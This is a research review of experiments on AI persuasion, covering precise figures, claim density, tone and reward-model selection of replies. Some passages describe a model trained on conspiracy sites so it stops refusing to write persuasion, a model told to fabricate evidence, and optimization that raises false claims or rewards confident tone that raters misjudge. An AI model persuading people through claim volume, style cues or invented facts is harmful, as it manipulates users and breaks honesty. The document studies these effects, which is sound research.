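A number can also help an argument by being easy to remember. Nguyen and colleagues showed 1,047 people three news snippets containing either precise figures, such as 28,752 students admitted out of 41,282 applicants, or the same figures rounded to one digit. They counted any answer within 10% of the precise value as correct, even for people who had seen only the rounded one. People who had read round figures still recalled more of them correctly (68% against 49%). The gap was wider (60% against 27%) when people had to work something out from the figures, such as the share of applicants admitted.

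Many of the errors with precise figures were large. Some people recalled 40,108 as about 400,000, because they remembered the first digit but lost track of how many digits followed. Readers also seem to dislike long strings of digits. In a survey of 72 people, about 80% thought two or three leading digits looked right in a news story, as in "5.3 million" rather than "5,252,454".

An argument that depends on readers comparing quantities would therefore usually work better with round figures. But an optimizer that measures belief right after the message, while the figures are still on screen, would not detect that readers later forget them.

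Whether training teaches an AI to use precise numbers depends on how its performance is scored. An AI trained to bargain with members of the public might learn to name precise prices if it were scored on how far the other side moved from the opening offer. Mason and colleagues' results suggest that precise prices would help much less if it were scored on the final price. The Danish experiments give little reason to expect that training an AI to argue about public policy would favour decimals, though they tested single figures and not whole arguments. Precision is also separate from claim density, because "32.7%" and "about a third" each count as one claim. If an AI persuades people by stating many figures, the precision of those figures may contribute nothing to its success.

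## Do cues or facts and arguments do more of the work?

Claims that contain precise figures may make a policy argument much more persuasive, even if the precision itself adds little. To compare form with content, we need studies that measure how both affect the same outcome, such as how much people's attitudes change.

### Evidence and style in human messages

In the elaboration likelihood model, elaboration means how much someone thinks about the arguments in a message. The model predicts that people who are willing and able to think respond mainly to the quality of the arguments, and that everyone else relies more on cues. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes a 1983 experiment with a magazine advertisement. Participants who expected to choose that kind of product soon responded to the strength of the advertisement's claims, while the others responded to whether a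 celebrity endorsed it. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis pooled 134 effects and broadly confirmed this pattern.

O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed Carpenter's data on strong and weak arguments, using 13 effects from 1,684 people, and found an average correlation of r = 0.19 (about d = 0.39) between argument strength and persuasion. Their whole review covers 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants, and the median effect of the 30 choices a writer might make was about r = 0.10 (d = 0.2). The table compares two choices about content with four that are mostly about style.

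| Choice | Average r | Approximate d | Likely range of r in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or less evidence | 0.225 | 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 0.19 | 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| Vivid or pallid message | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Faster or slower speech | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.39 to 0.50 |
| Rhetorical questions or statements | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.10 to 0.22 |
| More or less intense language | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.20 to 0.23 |

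The last column gives 95% prediction intervals, which show where the effect in the next study probably lies, whereas confidence intervals show where the average effect probably lies. Faster speech persuades slightly better than slower speech on average, but in a new study it could easily do much better or much worse. More evidence has the largest average effect in the table, and its interval is the only one that stays above zero. That effect is still ordinary for the field. *Sixty years of quantitative communication research summarized* found an average r of 0.21 across 149 meta-analyses of all kinds of communication.

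These figures favour content, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. None of the 30 choices is about ease of reading or the precision of numbers, and only intense language comes close to confident tone. The size of the argument-strength effect also depends on how bad the weak arguments were. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* describes an experiment in which about 160 people rated features of a shower foam. Features backed by strong arguments averaged 6.51, and those backed by weak ones averaged 4.24. Changing the source from a group seen as warm but incompetent to one seen as competent but cold made a difference of only 0.48 points. A persuader whose arguments are already decent has less to gain from improving them than the gap between strong and weak arguments suggests.

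It is also unclear whether more evidence persuades people because of its content. O'Keefe and Hoeken took their data on the amount of evidence from Stiff's *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, where such information is one of the "cues" in the title. In the elaboration likelihood model, the number of arguments alone can sway people who pay little attention to any of them.

### Taking the evidence out of a conversation

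Costello and colleagues tested the facts-first view by removing possible causes of an AI's success one at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI restated each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with GPT-4, a 2023 model. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the standard conversation or a variation on it.

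| Conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| No Facts: the AI must persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Concise: the AI must be as brief as it can while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Just-the-Facts: the AI must inform and not persuade | 11.6 |
| Adversarial: the researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
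| Overt: participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |

Only the No Facts version did detectably worse than the standard one. Of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it after a No Facts conversation, compared with 16.5% after a standard one. The 3.8-point fall in belief after No Facts conversations may even overstate what an AI can do without evidence. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had talked to an AI about an unrelated topic. If an unrelated conversation would have had the same result in the first experiment, removing the evidence eliminated about three-quarters of the effect.

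The AI replaced the evidence with other material. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and used many more stories and analogies. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked the believer to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Some believers may have found this irritating. The experiment therefore compares evidence with one particular substitute, and a better substitute might have lost less of the persuasive effect.

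The failure to find other differences is weaker evidence than it looks. Each comparison with the standard conversation had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, and would usually have missed much smaller ones. The intervals around the estimates are more informative. The concise AI's true effect was probably between 1.5 points smaller and 6.9 points larger than the standard one, so brevity is unlikely to have reduced the effect much. But telling people about the AI's purpose could have reduced its effect by as much as 6.1 points, so its apparent neutrality may matter a good deal.

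The experiment also supports a narrower conclusion about rhetorical skill than Costello and colleagues draw. GPT-4 wrote the messages in every version, including No Facts, and was never instructed to write badly. The results therefore show that a language model's usual prose cannot replace evidence, but the experiment did not test whether the same evidence would have worked as well in clumsy or hesitant prose.

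When asked what had persuaded them, most participants whose belief had fallen mentioned facts, evidence and logic. This is weak support for the view that facts persuade more than cues do, because someone persuaded partly by a claim's smooth wording would probably still give the claim as the reason. The AI's messages provide somewhat better evidence. Belief fell further when the opening message contained more factual rebuttal or more references to sources and experts, while rapport and stories made no detectable difference. However, the researchers did not vary these features separately, and the AI may have had more facts to offer against theories that were easier to refute.

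Trust in the source also seems to matter. In data from three experiments with 2,594 people, the AI's effect on belief was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a 7-point scale, although people who trust AI may differ in other ways too. The effect was still over 10 points among people with fairly low trust. How well facts persuade may depend partly on trust, because few people can check a claim about the temperature of steel in a burning building during a chat.

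The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and tested whether a conversation was necessary. A single message written for the individual believer had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, so patience, rapport and the chance to wear someone down can't explain most of the effect. Costello and colleagues also cite experiments in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, in which AI canvassers were much less persuasive when they could not use factual claims.

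### The same arguments in a different manner

In an experiment with 407 people in the UK, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, varied an AI's style but kept its arguments the same. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They then put questions to the AI, which suggested that the experts had exaggerated. The AI was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. It also gave either general explanations or ones that drew on the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

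The plain version persuaded people most. People's confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale when the AI's answers were only warm or only tailored than when they were plain. The version that was both warm and tailored did not differ significantly from the plain one. Warmth and tailoring each made the answers easier to read, so easier text was, if anything, less persuasive here. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, which may have diluted the arguments. After the researchers controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant.

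Differences of 7 points are too large to fit the idea that only content matters. But they don't support the cues-first view either, because the additions that one might expect to help made things worse. The effects also did not extend to decisions. In each of the four groups, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. The scenario was fictional and the arguments were opinions without factual claims, so people may have given the AI's manner more weight than they would have if they had facts to consider.

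### AI against champion debaters

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* varied how much an AI could say. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who held text conversations about policy with people in the UK. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI models had instructions to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier study of 77,000 people. The models changed people's attitudes by 6.0 percentage points more than the debaters did.

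The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. First, they gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's attitude and what the AI would have written instead. The coached debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain of 1.0 point in persuasion could easily be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

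The second method was to make the AI write shorter messages and send them more slowly. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second. Under the limits it wrote about 55 words and took 92 seconds, much like a debater. The number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits reduced people's ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned from it, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the AI understood them fell by about half as much.

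This suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply, but the limits changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims. The researchers also compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of human persuader or AI. The average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were (R² = 0.89). The figure was about the same among the human groups alone, although there were only four. The number of claims was also more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words.

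The R² of 0.89 describes group averages, so it does not mean that claims explain 89% of why some people changed their minds and others did not. The researchers also did not randomly assign the number of claims, and the models that made the most claims may have been better at other things too. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation but did no better than the coached debaters, who made far fewer. If the debaters' 54% increase amounted to 1.6 extra claims, as the researchers report, they went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6.

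A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Suppose the AI became less persuasive only because it made fewer claims, and each halving has the same effect. Going from 37 claims to 12 made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive, or about 2.6 points per halving. The coached debaters should then have been over 3 points less persuasive than the slowed-down AI. Perhaps they chose their claims better or built more of a relationship with the other person. Or perhaps the 92-second waits made the AI less persuasive for reasons unrelated to claims.

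Confident wording does not explain the AI's lead. The AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for all three did not reduce its lead. This fits the suspicion that the maximizers in the quiz experiment were only a sign of something else in Claude's writing. The results could also differ because the tasks did. A quiz taker has to choose between two answers and may have little besides the wording to judge by, while someone discussing policy can consider the arguments.

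### Are many claims a reason or a cue?

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² = 0.75 compared with 0.89). With only 13 groups, that difference alone would not prove much, but people's reactions are consistent with it. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

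*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists three possible explanations for why more claims go with more persuasion, but the data are not enough to distinguish between them. Suppose the bicycle leaflet contains a dozen facts about registration. First, each fact might persuade a cyclist a little. Second, most of the facts might make no difference to her, but a longer list is more likely to include the one she cares about, such as that registration is free. In both cases the facts give her reasons. Third, she might skim the list, see how long it is and decide that the city must have a strong case. The number of claims is then a cue, because a dozen other facts would have worked just as well.

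The cyclist's inference is often sensible. A person with a weak case usually runs out of things to say, so a long list of facts suggests a strong case or at least a well-informed speaker. But a language model can produce a dozen plausible facts for almost any position, so a long list from a model is much weaker evidence of either. If people judge the list by its length, claim density has the same weakness as confident tone and precise numbers.

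People who fail to notice false claims may still be weighing the arguments rather than just counting them, because an invented fact can also work as a reason. To separate the effects of reasons and cues, researchers need to vary how good the arguments seem while keeping their number the same.

In the last of four experiments in *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) showed 123 young adults a hospital group's advertisement for an annual health check. Everyone read one strong argument, that the check can detect heart disease early. Some also read three arguments that other people had rated as moderately strong, such as that the check would save the health system money. Others also read three very weak arguments, such as that the check offered a break from the daily routine.

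| Arguments in the advertisement | Average attitude (1–5) |
|---|---|
| One strong | 3.56 |
| One strong and three moderate | 4.07 |
| One strong and three very weak | 3.11 |

Both longer advertisements contained four arguments, but their effects differed by almost one standard deviation. If people had just counted arguments, both would have been more persuasive than the single argument. In two of the other experiments, about a railway line and a swimming pool, adding weak arguments also made a strong one less persuasive. In the remaining experiment, about a cultural centre, adding "weak" arguments increased persuasion, but participants had rated them as nearly as strong as the moderate ones.

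The samples were small and several of the differences were only just significant. Still, participants had little stake in these issues, and according to the elaboration likelihood model, that is when people are most likely to count arguments. But four arguments are easier to assess one by one than 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. The AI's claims were also probably seldom as weak as the argument about a break from routine. People may consider each claim when there are few and go by the overall impression when there are many.

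Some evidence suggests that people give credit for an explanation without judging it well. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw its explanation, in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. More persuasive wording did not meaningfully change the accuracy of people's decisions.

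Long, fast messages could also persuade by leaving people no time to object. According to Simply Psychology, moderate distraction can make a weak message more persuasive because it interrupts people's counterarguments. An AI that sends 300 words at once may have a similar effect, which the limits on message length and speed would have removed.

If the AI persuaded people mainly by discouraging thought, its effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders. In the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes based on cues don't last as long as those based on considered arguments. The researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which counts against it having relied more on cues.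 But this is a weak test because so little of either effect was left.

The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted better. In the original study of such conversations, which Costello and colleagues cite, it was still about the same size after two months. That may be because the AI addressed each believer's own reasons, or because the effect was measured after two months rather than ten.

A more direct test would show all readers the same five claims and tell some readers that the five came from a list of forty. If the number of claims works as a cue, mentioning the longer list should make the five more persuasive. Another test could hold message length and the number of claims fixed and vary how relevant the claims are to the reader's concerns. If claims work as reasons, the relevant ones should persuade much better.

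### Why one AI could be brief without losing influence

Shorter messages seem to have had different effects in the two main studies. Making the AI concise did not detectably reduce its influence on conspiracy believers, while slowing it down reduced its influence on policy attitudes by almost a third.

| | Conspiracy beliefs | UK policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words per AI message | From about 410 to 200 | From 294 to 55 |
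| Factual claims per conversation | From 26 to 18 | From 37 to 12 |
| Waiting time | No added delay | From under 1 second to 92 |
| Change in the AI's effect (points) | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) | −4.2 (−5.5 to −2.8) |

Much of the difference may come from how much was cut. The concise AI still wrote nearly four times as much per message as the slowed-down one, and its claims fell by only a third, from 26 to 18. If each halving of the number of claims reduced the AI's effect by 2.6 points in both settings, that drop would have reduced it by about 1.5 points. The experiment was far too small to detect a change of that size reliably, although 1.5 points is at the very edge of the interval in the table. The results on conspiracy beliefs therefore can't rule out an effect of claim density as large as the one in the policy study, but they don't support one either.

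The two AIs also cut different things. When GPT-4 had to be brief, it mostly cut expressions of rapport and kept the evidence. Almost half of its remaining claims were specific facts, about the same share as before. The other AI, limited to 55 words, had less choice because there was not much rapport left to cut. Its replies were also delayed, which may explain some of its loss in persuasiveness.

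The topics may matter too. A conspiracy believer has told the AI why they believe the theory, so the AI knows which claims to answer. Someone who doubts the moon landing because the flag stood out may only need to learn that a rod held up its top edge. Ten more facts about the landing may then add little. Costello and colleagues suggest for similar reasons that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount.

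In a conversation about policy, a person who mildly opposes a proposal may not have a particular reason that the AI can refute, so the AI has to try several arguments and see which ones matter to that person. More claims would then help even if each person responds to only two or three. This would explain both sets of results without assuming that people count claims. It also fits the coached debaters' success with fewer than five claims per conversation, if they chose their claims well.

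## What selection for real belief change has favoured

Each extra claim may give a message another chance to raise something the reader cares about. If so, selecting replies that change minds should favour those with more claims. It should also favour a confident tone or smooth prose if those change minds too.

### What makes a feature easy to find

Selection can only exploit differences among the drafts, so even a strong cue may have little effect on which draft is chosen. Suppose confident wording adds 2 points of belief compared with hedged wording. If half of a model's drafts hedge, a difference of one standard deviation in tone changes belief by 1 point. If only one draft in fifty hedges, it changes belief by 0.28 points, and most sets of 12 drafts contain no hedged reply.

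A simple model shows how this affects the outcome of best-of-k selection. Assume that the features of a draft vary independently and follow bell curves, and that their effects add up. For each feature, let b be the number of points by which one standard deviation really moves belief, and a the number of points the scorer credits it with. Then

predicted gain = m × √(sum of a²)

actual gain = m × (sum of a × b) / √(sum of a²)

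where m is again the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For an accurate scorer, a equals b for every feature, and the two gains are the same. Each feature's share of the gain is then its share of the variance in scores, or b² divided by the sum of b². The squares mean that a feature with twice the effect contributes four times as much: selection moves it twice as far, and each step is worth twice as much.

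The table applies this to 12 drafts (m = 1.63). The effects in the second column are assumed, not measured. One scorer is accurate, and the other gives tone 1.6 points instead of 0.4. "Rise" is how far the winning reply exceeds the average draft, in standard deviations.

| Feature | Effect of one standard deviation (pp) | Accurate scorer: rise | Accurate scorer: gain (pp) | Scorer that overrates tone: rise | Scorer that overrates tone: gain (pp) |
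|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Confident tone | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.52 |
| Claim density | 1.2 | 1.53 | 1.83 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| Total | | | 2.1 | | 1.7 |

With the accurate scorer, 88% of the gain comes from claims and only a tenth from tone. The winning reply still sounds half a standard deviation more confident than the average draft. So even if selected replies sound more confident, tone may have contributed little to the persuasion.

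The scorer that overrates tone predicts a gain of 3.3 points, but the actual gain is 1.7. Tone now rises more than claim density does. A developer might overlook the lost 0.4 points of persuasion, but anyone reading the replies would notice the change in style.

A scorer with too little data can misjudge a feature. An experiment needs about 15.7/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups. That is about 930 people per group for legible print (d = 0.13) and about 65 for repetition (d = 0.49, an average estimate). Opinions on policy are harder to shift. If their standard deviation is 16 points, a cue that adds 1 point has a d of about 0.06, and detecting it takes about 4,000 people per group.

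More data does not help if the data mislead, as they would if persuaders used maximizers mainly with people who already agreed with them.

### Choosing among eight instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model was part of the largest study of AI persuasion, which *Science* published in December 2025. They ran three experiments in the UK with 76,977 participants (42,357 different people, since some took part more than once). Each participant rated their agreement with a stance on one of 707 political issues, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic, such as cats or dogs.

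The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven each described a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or deep canvassing, which means drawing out the person's views before arguing. GPT-4o then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87).

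| Instruction | Claims per conversation, third experiment | Persuasion compared with basic instruction, third experiment (pp) | Same comparison, all experiments (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| Mixture of strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Social norms | 12.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
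| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 | −1.5 |

The information instruction was the most persuasive, moving opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic one. Anyone who tested these eight instructions on real people and kept the most persuasive one would have chosen the one that produced the most claims. Across instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, though with so few instructions the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

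The social norms instruction is an exception. Models given this instruction had to show that other people supported the stance, with statistics where possible, and they made nearly three times as many claims as models given the basic instruction. Yet they persuaded people slightly less than models given the basic instruction in the third experiment, and almost 3 points less than models given the mixture of strategies, which made about the same number of claims. If persuasion depended only on the number of claims, the social norms instruction and the mixture should have done about equally well. Perhaps learning that many people support a policy gives someone less reason to support it than learning what the policy would do.

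Besides asking for facts, the information instruction told the model to make complex facts accessible, break them into "digestible pieces" and present them "clearly and authoritatively". This amounts to asking for fluency and a confident tone, so some of the instruction's lead could come from those cues. The debate instruction asked for "knock-down arguments" in the manner of a professional advocate, which should also produce a confident tone, but it did more than 1.5 points worse in the third experiment. That suggests a confident tone is not enough to match the information instruction, but it doesn't show how much the tone contributed to that instruction's lead.

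Comparing models that all received the information instruction gives another reason not to equate claims with persuasion. These figures are from the third experiment:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share rated accurate | Persuasion compared with control group (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
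| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

Grok-3 made the most claims but was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o. The models differ in many other ways, but selecting only for the number of claims would not have identified the most persuasive model.

### Choosing among replies

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o as their reward model. They split the conversations from their first experiment into partial ones and trained the model to predict from each how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To keep it from overfitting, they also trained it to predict other things, such as the person's next message and how much that person would enjoy the conversation.

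The data were plentiful enough to reveal small, general effects. The study's standard errors imply that opinions after a conversation varied by about 16 points among people who started with the same opinion. With 56,283 conversations, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a feature that appeared in half of them and added 0.4 points. That is about the size assumed for fluency in the worked example. But for most issues there were fewer than 40 persuasive conversations, so an argument specific to one issue would have had to add about 15 points. General habits therefore had the same advantage as in the earlier example with 1,000 topics. (The reward model started out as a capable language model, though, so it may already have had some idea of what makes an argument good.)

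The table shows what changed when the reward model chose the replies. The open models were versions of Llama 3.1 that the researchers had trained for conversation. The frontier models were GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o, all among the leading models of early 2025.

| | Open models, second experiment | Frontier models, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts per turn | 12 | 20 |
| Persuasion | +2.3 pp | +0.8 pp |
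| Claims per conversation | +1.15 | +0.32 |
| Share of claims rated accurate | −2.2 points | −0.3 points |
| "I feel like I learned a lot" (0–100) | +3.3 | +0.8 |

The open models' gain was large compared with their original effect of 7.3 points. Selection made the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The extra claims explain little of this gain. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 more claims should add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.3. For the frontier models, the extra claims should add 0.1 of the 0.8 points, a similar share. The value of a claim may vary by setting, but even the 0.49 points per claim found in an analysis of the second experiment alone would explain only a quarter of the 2.3 points.

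How much participants felt they had learned accounts for more. Across the eight instructions, each extra point on that scale went with 0.40 points more persuasion, so a rise of 3.3 points would correspond to 1.3 of the 2.3 points of persuasion. Perhaps the reward model chose replies whose facts were more relevant but not much more numerous. But people may also feel they have learned more from prose that is clear or sounds authoritative, so this result doesn't rule out a role for cues.

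The design also limited how far selection could favour claims. All the drafts at a given turn followed the same instruction, so the reward model could not replace a story with a list of statistics. In the worked example, halving the effect of one standard deviation of claim density, from 1.2 to 0.6 points, reduces claim density's share of the gain from 88% to 64%, with the effects of tone and fluency unchanged.

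The formula predicts that selection favours claims heavily when the options vary a lot in how many they contain, and a further analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues fits this prediction. They used machine learning to predict which combinations of model, instruction, training and personalization would be most persuasive. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims, compared with 9.4 points and 5.6 claims for the average conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points, though this figure is rough because the selected combinations also used better models.

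Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models gained less because their replies are more consistent, which left the reward model less to choose between. If the reward model judged both kinds of model equally well, the formula implies that the frontier drafts varied about 30% as much in their true effect. Alternatively, the reward model may have been worse at judging replies from models it had not seen in training. But its smallest gain in the third experiment, 0.3 points, was for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had written more than half of its training conversations, although the differences between models are small enough to be chance. In the second experiment, selection had no detectable effect on frontier models.

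### Copying what worked

A simpler method is to train a model to imitate successful conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues took conversations with the more persuasive models, kept the quarter in which people's opinions had moved furthest beyond what their background and initial views predicted, and trained the open models on about 9,000 of them. This increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

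Noise may be the reason. If the true persuasiveness of conversations varies by 2 points while reported opinions vary by 16, mostly for other reasons, the top quarter of conversations would be only about 0.3 points more persuasive than average. Most of them would have succeeded because of the listener. The reward model learned from equally noisy outcomes, but these included the failures, and it could score a dozen drafts at every turn.

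A smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive texts. They then trained it to imitate a collection of arguments. Finally, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim to train it to prefer the one that had moved readers' ratings much more. Groups of about 160 to 180 Americans each read texts on ten political issues from one version of the model.

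Imitating arguments made the model more persuasive than it had been after the conspiracy training (d = 0.30), but training on the pairs added almost nothing (d = 0.03). The second result is more relevant here because only that stage rewarded belief change. Selecting for belief change might still work better than this result suggests. The 95% interval includes an improvement up to about three-quarters as large as the one from imitation. The pairs also came from the same collection as the arguments the model had already imitated. If each score came from one reader, many winning arguments may have won because their readers were easier to persuade.

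Puzzlingly, Dalmiere and colleagues also found that GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, even though the researchers had told the model to persuade and given it information about each reader. By contrast, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study, and their measure may not have picked up persuasion well.

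The two studies may have reached different results on imitation because their models had different starting points. A model just trained on text from conspiracy websites can learn a lot by imitating ordinary arguments, while one already trained for conversation and told to persuade has less to learn. Neither study shows that optimizing for belief change makes a model rely on cues when it fails to find better arguments. The method that failed in each study may have found very little of either.

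### False claims as a by-product

Selection for persuasion reduced accuracy. When the reward model chose the open models' replies, the share of claims that a fact-checking AI rated as accurate fell by 2.2 points. Accuracy fell more when researchers asked the models for more facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims under this instruction and 78% under the others. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

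This could mean that false claims persuade better than true ones, or that a model told to give more facts runs out of those it can state reliably. To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than the same model given the ordinary information instruction, but the difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 0.3).

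Permission to lie barely changed the accuracy of the model's claims. About 73% were accurate, compared with about 75% under the ordinary instruction, so the test was weaker than the instruction suggests. The experiment does not support the idea that permission to lie makes a model more persuasive, but it cannot show what would happen if a model fabricated most of its evidence.

The researchers also compared the number of inaccurate claims with persuasion across all the conditions in each experiment, controlling for the total number of claims. A larger share of inaccurate claims was not associated with significantly more persuasion in any experiment. In the third experiment, each accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 points more persuasion, and each inaccurate claim with almost no increase. Grok-3 may account for much of that difference, since it made many false claims and was not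 especially persuasive. In the later study of expert persuaders, by contrast, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

If adding claims raises the score and the score does not measure accuracy, false claims can increase even if they persuade no better than true ones. Both studies point to this problem for developers.

### What happened to tone, readability and decimals?

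Hackenburg and colleagues measured how many claims the models made, how accurate those claims were and how much people felt they had learned. They did not report whether the replies chosen by the reward model sounded surer, were easier to read or contained more precise numbers, so their results cannot rule out that selection favoured these cues. The number of claims leaves most of the reward model's gain unexplained. Tone or fluency could have contributed substantially to that gain. Better-chosen facts, sound arguments that contain no checkable facts, and replies that deal more directly with what the person said could also have contributed.

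The experiments are evidence against a strong version of the cues-first view, in which an optimizer changes only the style, not the content. Selecting among replies increased the number of claims, even though all the drafts followed the same instruction, and selecting among whole strategies increased it much more. But if the facts-first view is right, claims or their relevance should account for most of the gain, and nobody measured relevance.

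*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) examined AI shopping assistants that promoted sponsored products. The researchers used LIWC-22, a program that counts different kinds of words in a text, to compare how the assistants described sponsored and other products. These measures statistically accounted for 74% of the difference in persuasion between two versions of the assistant. This doesn't show that style caused 74% of the difference, because word counts also reflect content, and the researchers did not vary the wording.

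The shopping study also found that people were more likely to choose a sponsored product when the assistant hedged more unevenly. If most of the hedges were about rival products, they could have had the same effect as confident praise for the sponsored one. An optimizer that works this way might not raise the average confidence of its messages. The messages could express confidence about one option and doubt about the other, and a count of hedges over the whole conversation would not show the difference.

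The drafts the reward model rejected would provide a better test than a new survey of finished conversations, because the language model wrote them for the same person, at the same point in the conversation, as the chosen reply. Researchers with a full set of drafts could compare the chosen reply with the rest on hedges, sentence length, decimals, number of claims and how directly it answered the person's last message. This would show which features the reward model favoured, without differences in how easily people are persuaded affecting the comparison. To learn whether those features changed people's minds, researchers would then have to vary them one at a time in new conversations, for example by removing the hedges from a reply while leaving its facts alone.

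## What training against raters and simulated listeners has favoured

Few developers have asked people on a large scale how their beliefs changed, so most training relies on raters' preferences or simulated listeners. If either overrates confident tone, selection can increase confidence of tone more than claim density, as in the earlier example with 12 drafts.

Projects that start from people's reports may also rely on other scorers. Dalmiere and colleagues built their training pairs from changes in readers' ratings, but chose their training settings by having another model label sample texts as coherent or gibberish.

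### Raters miss errors in assertive text

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, such as repetition and factual mistakes. Other workers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing the request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Training a model on overall quality ratings therefore rewards accuracy only weakly.

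In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they did not. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, though they acknowledge that their own judgments may not be unbiased. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors in all the texts, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They even thought that cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary texts did, when the researchers found fewer. (Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

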